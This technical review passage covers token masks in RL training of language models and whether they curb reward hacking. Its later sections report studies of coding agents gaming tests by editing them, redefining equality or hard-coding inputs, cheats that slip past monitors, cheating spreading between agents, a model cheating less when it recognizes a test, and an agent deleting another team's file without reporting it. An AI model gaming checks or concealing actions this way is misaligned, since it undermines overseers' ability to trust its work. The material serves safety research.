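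A model that reasons in hidden vectors instead passes lists of numbers from one step to the next without turning them into tokens, so it can do part of the work without leaving any text for an overseer to read. Huang and colleagues say that fully hidden representations may be useful for an agent's internal reasoning, but that an agent using a search engine or a website has to produce commands that other software can carry out.

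## What can training still teach once tokens are masked?

CoLA's frozen world model can produce at most 64 different tokens in any state, and reinforcement learning can't change which ones. A mask computed from a fixed model sets a similar permanent limit, while a mask recomputed from the current policy can admit new tokens as training goes on. How much either mask limits learning depends on how often a good solution needs a token to which the model assigns low probability. Most of the changes that reinforcement learning makes involve tokens the model already ranked near the top, so removing the least likely tokens probably does little harm. Masks that keep only a handful of tokens are riskier, because some moderately unlikely tokens seem to matter for exploration.

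### How an excluded token can come back

If a token is masked in a given state during both sampling and the update, the model learns nothing directly about that token there, because the token's entry in the logit gradient A(e_a − π̃) is always zero. Its logit can still change indirectly, because it is the dot product of h, the last layer's output vector for the text so far, and w, the token's row in the output matrix. Training on the allowed tokens changes h, and training in other states changes both h and w.

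Suppose a top-k mask with k = 2 allows only "So" and "Thus" in the running example, and the model samples "Thus" with an advantage of +1. The update moves h towards the row for "Thus" and away from the row for "So". Let all rows have length 1, and let "Hence" be an excluded tail token whose row has a dot product of 0.9 with the row for "Thus" and 0.5 with the row for "So". The change in h raises the logit of "Hence" by 2/3 × (0.9 − 0.5), or about 0.27, times the learning rate. If the rows for "So" and "Thus" have a dot product of 0.5, the same change raises the logit of "Thus" by about 0.33 times the learning rate, although "Thus" also gains from the update to its own row.

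An excluded synonym's score can therefore rise along with an allowed word's. Yehudai and colleagues used this same carry-over between similar tokens to speed up learning in translation. But the effect depends on how similar the tokens are, not on whether the excluded one would work better here.

### Fixed and updated masks

Suppose that, in the same state, "So" leads to an average reward of 0.2, "Thus" to 0.5 and "But" to 1, and that training changes only the logits in this state. As long as a fixed top-2 mask excludes "But", training can at best teach the model to always write "Thus", for an average reward of 0.5.

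A top-2 mask that is updated during training starts with the same two words. Training lowers the logit of "So" and raises that of "Thus" by the same amount, while the logit of "But" doesn't change. Once the first two logits have each moved by log(0.6/0.09), or about 1.9, "So" drops to third place. The next time the mask is updated, "But" replaces "So" as one of the two allowed words. The model then writes "But" about once in 23 attempts, gets a higher reward when it does, and can learn to prefer it.

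The type of mask affects what training can still teach. At the same point, "Thus" has 91% of the probability over the whole vocabulary, so a top-p mask with p = 0.9 would allow only "Thus" and stop direct learning in that state. A min-p mask would keep out a tail token for much longer. With a fraction of 0.1, a token with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷ would have to become about 300,000 times as likely, relative to the top token, before the mask allowed it, without the model ever sampling it in that state.

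An updated mask can also exclude tokens that were previously allowed, as just happened to "So". If "So" later turned out to be useful, it would have to return by the same indirect routes. A developer can avoid some of this by widening the mask on a schedule, though Li, Mishra and colleagues found that their schedule did no better than allowing 20 tokens throughout.

### How far a fixed mask lets the policy move

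A fixed mask does guarantee something about the distance from the reference model. If every allowed token has a reference probability of at least p, then since the policy can't give any token a probability above 1,

log(π̃/π_ref) ≤ log(1/p)

at every token. The average of this log-ratio over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence, so the same limit applies to that.

With p = 0.05, the limit is about 3 per token, or 3,000 for a response of 1,000 tokens. Training could make a particular response 20¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, or about 10¹³⁰¹, without exceeding this limit. Top-k masks guarantee even less, because they have no minimum probability. In the running example, a top-k mask with k = 4 admits a token with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷, which raises the limit for that token to 15.4.

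A KL penalty can limit the policy much more tightly than a mask. Foster and colleagues' bound of e^(R/β), described earlier, limits the best policy's log-ratio for a whole response to R/β. With a reward range R of 1 and β = 0.03, that is about 33, regardless of the response's length. To match this over 1,000 tokens, a fixed mask would have to exclude every token with a reference probability below 0.967, leaving at most one token to choose at each step. With β = 0.001, the penalty's limit is 1,000, much closer to the mask's.

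However, the penalty's limit applies only to the best policy, which a training run may not find, and the limit grows with the range of the reward. The mask's limit holds throughout training and for any reward, but it doesn't stop training from reducing an allowed token's probability to almost nothing.

### Does pruning leave the solutions intact?

Pang and colleagues argue that pruning sets no upper bound on performance, but their top-4 mask excluded 4.7% of the tokens in labelled mathematics solutions. At that rate, a 200-token solution would contain more than nine excluded tokens on average. If exclusions were independent, the mask would allow every token in such a solution with probability 0.953²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 100,000.

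The misses aren't independent. Pang and colleagues report that the misses mostly occur at the very beginning of an answer or involve infrequent symbols, and consider them unimportant to the reasoning. If the misses were concentrated in a few solutions, many others would remain available, but if most solutions open with an unlikely word, a single miss at the start would exclude each of them.

A masked model may also be able to word the same solution differently. In one of Pang and colleagues' examples, the promising next tokens include "Total", "It", "So", "The" and "In". If a mask excluded "In", the model could still write "So in total" and continue with the same calculation. A specific digit, variable or symbol is harder to replace. If the next step needs one that the mask excludes, the model has to write that step differently or use a different method.

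A moderate mask can leave the right answer reachable on most problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sampled from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with top-p at 0.95. Before any reinforcement learning, at least one of 256 attempts was right on 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, so the mask left some route to the right answer on nearly all of them. On AIME 2025, which has 30 harder problems, the figure was 53.3%. The mask didn't necessarily block the rest, since the right responses may have been too improbable to appear in 256 attempts.

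Pang and colleagues found higher coverage for the model's own correct answers, but those answers come only from problems the model already solved. If a solution depended on a token with a probability of 0.001, the model would find it in ten attempts at most 1% of the time, so the problem would almost never be included in the measurement.

Solutions to problems a model has yet to learn seem to contain more low-probability tokens than solutions to problems it can already solve, and a tight mask might remove these tokens. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *The Invisible Leash*. They measured how well a 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 questions that this model could solve but a version with more reinforcement learning could not, the original model's perplexity was 1.70, which corresponds to a typical token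 probability of about 0.59. On questions that neither version solved, it was 8.76, which corresponds to about 0.11. Part of this gap may reflect an unfamiliar style, since the gap was much smaller for solutions by DeepSeek-R1, from which the model had originally learned to reason.

### Which tokens does training change?

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how ordinary training, without a mask, changes token probabilities. It compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. One, SimpleRL, used GRPO, and the other used DAPO, which has a higher upper clipping limit and no KL penalty.

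One study compared models' next-token probabilities before and after training, at every position in responses written by the trained models. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each distribution's KL divergence from the midpoint between the two. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised training on example answers changed the probabilities at many more positions. The divergence is a poor measure of changes among very unlikely tokens, since it barely moves when a token's probability rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴.

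The few positions that change account for the gains. Meng and colleagues had one model write a response but used the other model's token wherever the two diverged by more than a threshold. The table shows how many tokens they had to replace to roughly match the other model's accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Main model | Tokens taken from | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
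|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On AIME 2025, replacing 13 of the base model's tokens with tokens from SimpleRL raised its accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were replaced, so no single token was decisive.

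Replacing a small number of tokens can still change behaviour a lot. If the base model gave each of 38 necessary tokens a probability of 0.3, it would choose all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Meng and colleagues also found that the base tokens that ruined the trained models' answers were mostly plausible, and often interchangeable to a human reader. Wording that looks equivalent may therefore lead the model to a different answer, which weakens the argument that a masked model can always rephrase.

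The most relevant finding for masks is that training mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At positions where the base and trained models clearly diverged, the trained model's top token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens there, and almost none of SimpleRL's, had a base probability below 0.01.

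The exceptions could still be numerous. If the DAPO shares also applied to the 280 replaced tokens, a fixed top-3 mask would exclude up to 56 of them per response, and a fixed threshold of 0.01 would exclude about 14. Meng and colleagues warn that these rare promotions may matter and note that the stronger DAPO model makes more of them. An updated mask might admit some of these tokens later in training, but nobody has measured how many.

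### The direction of the change

Divergence shows that two distributions differ, but not which model gives a token the higher probability. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) therefore used a signed measure, the token's log-probability after training minus its log-probability before. They let the base model sample a token and replaced it if training had made it much less likely. Across three pairs of models, replacing about 10% of tokens this way was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. Selecting positions by divergence or entropy took more replacements.

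They found that the tokens whose probability rose most usually had low probabilities both before and after training. They attribute this to the size of the update, which for a sampled token is proportional to 1 − π. But "low-probability" covers a wide range of probabilities. If every token in the running example had the same absolute advantage, "Thus" and "But" would together contribute 54% of the total size of the updates, and the whole tail would contribute less than 2%.

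Huang, Meng and colleagues also tested truncation directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO, sampling its responses at different top-p settings. Even p = 0.95 gave substantially worse results than sampling from the whole vocabulary, and lower values were worse still. They conclude that low-probability tokens are essential for learning to reason.

The top-p experiment is the strongest evidence here that a mask can limit learning, but the cause is unclear. The filter is described only as part of sampling, so the update probably still covered the whole vocabulary. That would create a support mismatch, which can seriously harm training on its own. Pang and colleagues applied the mask in both sampling and the update, and got better results with only four tokens than with the whole vocabulary, at least over 200 training steps. Repeating the top-p experiment with the sampling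 mask stored and reused in the update would show whether the missing tokens or the mismatch caused the decline.

A second experiment doesn't have this problem. Huang, Meng and colleagues kept the whole vocabulary but gave more weight to updates for less likely tokens. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 42.1% to 43.8% for one model and from 44.3% to 46.8% for another. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by more, from 57.9% to 62.3% and from 69.2% to 72.5%. When they gave more weight to likely tokens instead, the first model reached a similar average accuracy, 43.1%, but solved only 53.6% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. That run also had a stricter clipping limit, which may explain part of the difference.

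### Rare tokens that help exploration

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, make a more specific case for unlikely tokens such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. They call these words reasoning sparks. During GRPO training, the model gradually stopped using them where its predictions were uncertain, and used them mainly where they were already very likely. An entropy bonus didn't help, because it also made irrelevant words such as "cost" more likely.

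Their method, Lp-Reg, protects some unlikely tokens without protecting all of them. It first builds a filtered copy of the policy's distribution, using a min-p rule with a fraction of 0.02. It then adds a penalty if the policy moves too far from this copy, but only when three conditions hold:

- the sampled token is among the least likely 1% or so in the batch
- it passed the filter
- the response scored worse than average

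In the running example, the filter's cut-off is 0.012, so it keeps "But", which has probability 0.09, and removes the whole tail. The penalty is the KL divergence of the copy from the policy, averaged over the copy's probabilities, so it becomes large if the policy gives almost no probability to a token that the copy still keeps.

The table shows the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using each method's best score during training.

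| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.56 | 57.43 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 23.32 | 50.40 |
| Best of the other methods tested | 51.49 | 57.51 |
| Lp-Reg | 52.54 | 60.17 |

By protecting moderately unlikely tokens, Lp-Reg also kept the larger model improving over about 3,000 steps, which took 81,204 GPU-hours. When the researchers removed the filter and so protected extremely unlikely tokens too, training collapsed.

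These results are compatible with masking the far tail. The cut-off in Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning is thousands of times lower than Lp-Reg's filter, so that mask would keep every token that Lp-Reg protects. A top-2 mask in the running example, by contrast, would remove "But", the kind of word that Lp-Reg is meant to preserve. Lp-Reg leaves tail tokens unprotected but doesn't forbid them, so the experiment doesn't test whether forbidding them would help.

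The filter can't perfectly separate useful words from useless ones. Huang, Xu and colleagues found that their exploratory words had higher probabilities on average than their irrelevant words. They chose the words in both groups themselves, and a word that is irrelevant in most problems may be the right one in others.

### Can training go beyond the base model?

A mask that preserves a model's existing solutions does little harm if reinforcement learning only makes those solutions more frequent, but it could do more harm if training can also teach new solutions, which the mask might block. Researchers study which is the case using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k indicates how many problems the model can solve at all.

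*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual questions. The trained models did better at pass@1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made correct answers more frequent but reduced the range of problems the model could solve. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend that range.

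With that many attempts, a model could reach some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

Less intuitively, their training with a KL penalty of β = 0.001 gave similar pass@1 to training without a penalty, but much lower pass@128. A loose theoretical limit on how far the policy can move therefore doesn't ensure that the model's outputs stay varied.

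Wu and colleagues counted the questions that models gained and lost through training, using up to 16,384 attempts per question. One 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained for an unusually long time, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance accounts for some of these changes, since a question with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 63% chance of being solved at least once in 1,000 attempts. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

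Without a mask, the softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response is possible. Training can make a solution common even if it was initially out of reach in practice. A fixed mask prevents this for any response that contains an excluded token.

Chen and colleagues accept that pass@k often falls, but dispute that this shows a lack of new abilities. Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies an almost 100% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Further updates on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but they still concentrate the policy on its most likely solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data in their experiment, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

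They also followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the refined method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. The experiments used one model and one training set.

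Other recent papers are also divided on whether training can add anything new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling a right one. It proposes preventing these losses before judging whether training adds anything. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that controlling the order of training problems can take a model beyond its base. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed a model's output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

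A mask could interfere with the kind of learning that Chen and colleagues describe. When all eight attempts fail, their update can only make the sampled tokens less likely, which without a mask shifts probability to all the other tokens, including some that the model has hardly ever tried. With a matched mask, that probability goes only to tokens the mask allows.

But a new solution doesn't have to contain any unusual tokens. If a response consists of 200 tokens that each have a probability of 0.3, the model will write it about once in 10¹⁰⁵ attempts. A top-4 mask would still allow every one of those tokens, since at most three tokens can have a probability of 0.3 or more. Training under a fairly tight mask could therefore go far beyond what the base model can do in practice. Pang and colleagues averaged only four attempts per question, which is too few to show whether their mask removed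 rare solutions. Comparing pass@256 after training with and without a matched mask would measure that effect directly.

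## Do restrictions prevent reward hacking and harmful behaviour?

A mask on unlikely tokens can stop a model from earning a high score with nonsense, because nonsense consists of unlikely tokens. The mask does little against fluent text that exploits a flawed reward. Restricting commands works better when the designer knows what a command does, but the model can often get the same effect with other commands. In the experiments on coding agents, the largest reductions in cheating came from hiding the tests, giving stricter instructions, and giving the model an extra option, such as reporting that a task is impossible.

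### Garbled text and fluent text

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the reward's designers did not intend. It happens because a reward usually measures something slightly different from what the designers want, and training makes whatever scores well more likely. Sometimes the result is garbled, as when the word-level booking system of Zhao and colleagues learned to list train numbers and days without forming sentences. In other cases the language is fine, as with the negotiating agents that kept rephrasing the same demand.

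A model can produce a response only if the mask allows every token in it, so even a loose mask is effective against text that is unlikely throughout. If a mask allowed each token of a garbled 100-token response independently with probability one half, it would allow the whole response about once in 10³⁰ cases. A fixed mask provides this protection throughout training, but a mask that is updated during training is less reliable because it can gradually admit odd tokens.

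Repetition is harder to block. The first repeat of a sentence may be unlikely, but language models tend to give a phrase more probability each time it recurs. After a few repeats, a mask built from the model's own probabilities allows the loop to continue. A top-p mask can even force the model to continue the loop, once the next token is so likely that the mask allows nothing else.

Restricting the action space doesn't prevent fluent reward hacking, because so many fluent responses remain. With four options at each of 1,000 steps, the model can still write 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², different responses. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them exploited the reward, about 10⁵⁰² would still exploit it. The same meaning can also be worded in many ways. If a misleading argument depends on 20 words, with three suitable choices for each, it has about 3.5 billion versions. A mask that removed one choice for each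 word would leave more than a million, and learning any one of them would be enough. A fixed mask also doesn't keep such a response rare, because its limit on the log-ratio still allows the response's probability to increase enormously over 1,000 tokens.

A mask could block a particular fluent exploit if every version of it needed the same excluded token. But the designer would have to know the exploit in advance, and correcting the reward would probably be better.

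### Did NLPO's mask prevent reward hacking?

In the film-review experiment, Ramamurthy and colleagues trained both PPO and NLPO with and without the KL penalty, so it also tests whether NLPO's mask counters reward hacking. Besides the sentiment classifier's scores, the table gives perplexity, people's average ratings of coherence and sentiment, and the number of word pairs that appeared only once in all the generated text.

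| Method | Sentiment (classifier) | Perplexity | Coherence (people) | Sentiment (people) | Word pairs used once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.60 | 3.10 | 47,620 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.46 | 3.58 | 45,158 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 0.611 | 33.8 | 3.49 | 3.61 | 46,294 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 3.16 | 4.36 | 31,181 |
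| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 | 3.16 | 4.41 | 31,714 |

Without the KL penalty, PPO and NLPO both learned to insert stock praise regardless of what the review was about. One PPO sample repeated "I highly recommend these movies!" several times, and an NLPO sample added "Highly recommended!!" mid-text. The number of word pairs used only once fell by about a third with either algorithm, and people found the two algorithms' texts equally incoherent. The KL penalty prevented most of these problems, and NLPO's mask made almost no difference.

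The penalty did not remove the problem completely. The NLPO model with the penalty continued a review that praised Al Pacino by writing about Oscar Wilde and then recommending the film twice in a row. The penalty also limited the gain in sentiment score, and some of the lost gain may have been legitimate, since the task was to write positive text.

The mask had so little effect partly because the texts that exploited the classifier consisted mostly of ordinary words, which a top-p mask allows. The perplexity figures support this explanation. If one token in ten had been a tail token from the running example, with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the other nine had been as predictable as before training, perplexity would have been about 106, not 41.

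The experiment is a weak test of whether masks block garbled text. The settings for both algorithms limited sampling to the 50 most likely tokens, so the PPO model couldn't write less likely tokens either. A better test would sample from the whole vocabulary and use a reward that can give garbled text a high score.

Other settings affected fluency more than the mask did. Removing the discount on later rewards raised perplexity from 33.5 to 41.0 with PPO and from 32.7 to 43.7 with NLPO. Sentiment rose slightly with PPO and fell slightly with NLPO.

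On a second task, the model had to write a sensible sentence containing a given set of words. Models that started without supervised training learned to repeat the words from the prompt. Ramamurthy and colleagues then subtracted a point for overlap with the prompt, but these models still exploited the reward. A mask can't easily prevent copying, because words in the prompt are often among the most likely tokens.

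The starting model affected the scores much more than the mask did. When the reward was CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human-written sentences, PPO scored 6.9 without supervised training and NLPO, which adds the mask, scored 4.0. After supervised training, they scored 15.5 and 15.7. When the reward was a different overlap measure, again without supervised training, NLPO did better than PPO, so the mask was not consistently harmful. Ramamurthy and colleagues point out that a mask from a model that knows little about the task will exclude the wrong tokens.

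CoLA's latent actions held up better against flawed reward models, though perhaps mainly because reinforcement learning left the part that writes the text unchanged.

### A short list of actions

Reward hacking doesn't require a large action space. In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent earned points for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The boat had only a few controls, and the agent used them as designed. Removing any of them would have made racing harder and left the scoring problem in place.

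A list of permitted actions can include harmful ones. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. The agent picks from the options each scene offers, so it can't make an invalid choice. Language models labelled the scenes for harms such as deception and power-seeking. The researchers found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, although steering the agents could improve the trade-off.

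In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used a classifier to steer agents away from immoral commands in 25 text adventure games, which they had annotated for morally significant actions. For each candidate command, the agent estimates Q, the total reward expected to follow. If the classifier is confident that a command is immoral, the method subtracts a fixed amount from that command's Q before the agent chooses.

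Suppose stealing a lantern has a value of 4 and buying it has a value of 2.5. If the method subtracts 10 from the value of stealing, the agent buys the lantern. This works like a mask as long as the subtracted amount is larger than any advantage the immoral command could have. If stealing had a value of 15, the agent would still steal, whereas a true mask would forbid the theft at any value.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that using a morality classifier to guide agents made them behave less immorally without hurting their performance in the games. The classifier was only 63.4% accurate on a test set filtered to be difficult. It also needs context, since "take lantern" is theft in a shop but harmless at home.

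Classifier errors matter more when an agent has many ways to do the same thing. If 20 harmful commands would each earn the same reward and the classifier misses each with probability 0.1, it misses at least one 88% of the time, and training then favours the commands it missed. False alarms matter more when a plan has many steps. If the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of harmless commands, a plan that needs 30 specific ones has all of them allowed only 21% of the time. The agent may find another plan, but a stricter classifier also blocks more of the alternatives.

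A designer could instead subtract points from the reward for harmful commands. According to the survey, each component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. If the reward includes a classifier, training rewards the agent for finding harmful commands that look harmless. A classifier used as a mask has a similar weakness, since the agent still earns the full reward for any harmful command that gets through.

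### Coding agents and their tests

A coding agent can pass its tests by solving the problem or by exploiting the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separated the two by making the problems impossible. In one version, a test was changed to contradict the written specification, for example by requiring an answer of 5 where the specification implied 4. In another, the original test was kept and a contradictory one was added. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

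The benchmark has 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software projects, each in both versions. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76% of the repairs with one changed test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the short problems with one changed test.

Some models edited the tests. Others redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, counted how often the test called a function so they could return different answers, or wrote special cases for the exact inputs in the test. The last three methods consist of valid code in files that the agent is supposed to change, so a grammar mask would allow them.

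When Zhong and colleagues then hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero. Most of the remaining passes came from code written to handle many possible tests. But the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary, solvable problems, because seeing the tests helps with honest programming too.

Letting the agents read the tests but not change them was a compromise that restored performance on ordinary problems and blocked the most direct form of cheating. It helped most with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated on 50% of the repairs with contradictory tests. When Claude models cheated on such repairs, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. If blocking edits removed those cheats and the model didn't switch methods, Opus 4.1's cheating rate would fall to about 10%. GPT-5 regularly used all four methods, so blocking one would leave it more alternatives.

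The table shows the effects of two changes that did not alter the models' access to the tests. The first was stricter instructions to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. The second was an extra option to end a task by submitting a request for human help. All the figures are for problems with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model | Problems | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
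| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Short | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | o3 | Short | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Repairs | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for help | GPT-5 | Repairs | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for help | o3 | Repairs | 49% | 12% |

Stricter instructions worked very well on short problems but much less well on repairs. The option to ask for help greatly reduced cheating by the two OpenAI models, with only a small loss on ordinary problems, but it reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The option may work partly because asking for help ends the task immediately, while an agent that has to keep submitting solutions gets more chances to cheat. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary repairs from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on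 contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

These experiments tested models that were already trained and didn't train any under the restrictions. In training, an agent makes far more attempts and earns a reward when it finds a method the designer overlooked. Blocking edits might therefore teach it to write special cases.

The option to ask for help would also need a suitable reward. Suppose cheating earns 1 when it succeeds, which is half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. A model that maximises reward asks for help on an impossible task only if doing so earns more than 0.5. But if asking for help always earns 0.6, the model will also give up on solvable problems that it would have solved 40% of the time. The reward therefore has to depend on whether the task was impossible, which the designer knows for deliberately broken problems but often doesn't know for ordinary ones.

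Checking the agent's work afterwards is also unreliable on complex tasks. Language model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42–65% on repair tasks. In one case, the agent justified code that contradicted the specification as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation. A monitor that missed half of such cheats would be a poor basis for masking harmful commands.

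### How often do current models cheat?

Cheating rates differ widely between models released in 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table also includes Claude and Grok figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

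| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so differences in the tasks can't explain a range from 0.8% to 62.8%. Differences in training probably explain much of it. The tracker compares finished models, not the same model trained with and without a mask, so it can't show whether restricting tokens contributed to the lower rates.

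The low rates may also depend on the model recognising a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment designed to tempt agents to cheat and added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. On a wider set of tests, peralice found cheating rates of roughly 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. The two models are level in Gray Swan's results, so a model's rate depends heavily on the choice of tests.

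Cheating can also go undetected. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says a model has cheated if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute uses a language model to find such cases, and treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss some.

Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

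Most agents copied a cheat even when its label showed that it had been rejected. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

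Vaid's results suggest that designers should control what agents read as well as what they do. The cheats spread through ordinary shared work, which masking unlikely tokens would not block. Removing a rejected solution from the shared record might help more than marking it as rejected, although some agents may see it before it is removed.

### Losing and adding safe options

Restrictions can also remove safe choices, as when a strict output format leaves a model no way to refuse. Masks based on probabilities can also remove refusals, but less visibly. Suppose a model is starting its reply to a harmful request. Three openings that lead to compliance have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.18, and one that leads to a refusal has 0.02. A top-p mask with p = 0.97 keeps the first three and removes the fourth. If the mask applies in both sampling and the update, training can penalise the replies that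 comply, but it can't directly reward the refusal. The model might still refuse later in the reply, or the mask might admit the refusal after other training has made it more likely. A designer who wants training to teach refusals can avoid relying on either possibility by having the mask always allow a few openings that lead to refusals.

Some researchers have added tokens for safe behaviour. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, taught models to use a reset token. When the model writes it, the software discards the response so far and the model starts again. Without such a token, a model tends to continue an unsafe answer once it has begun, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. The researchers trained the models on example responses and on pairs of better and worse responses. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the share of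 unsafe responses fell from 6.1% to 1.5%, with no loss of helpfulness.

Resetting lets the model recover from a mistake that a mask would have to prevent in advance, but the model still has to recognise that its answer is unsafe. Resetting also only discards text, so it can't unsend an email or restore a file that an agent has deleted. An agent would need the chance to reset before each command takes effect.

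In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used special tokens to control how often a model refuses requests. During training, each refusal begins with one of these tokens, either the same one for all refusals or a different one for each kind of request. A developer can later make the model refuse more or less often, without retraining it, by changing how readily the software selects that token. The developer still has to choose between answering some harmful requests and refusing some harmless ones.

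Both kinds of token can conflict with a mask. A reset token should be very unlikely in ordinary text, so a top-k or top-p mask will usually exclude it. If its probability rises only to 0.02 after a doubtful start, the mask in the example above could still remove it when it would be useful. Developers who combine the two methods therefore need to exempt these tokens from the mask during both sampling and the update.

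### What can a restriction guarantee?

A token mask prevents the model from writing excluded tokens at the steps where it applies, and a grammar mask ensures that the text follows the grammar. Neither determines what the text means or what a command does. Faisal reports that one agent in Gray Swan's tests had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The deletion command could have followed the grammar perfectly, and a grammar that forbade deletion would also have prevented the agent from doing its task.

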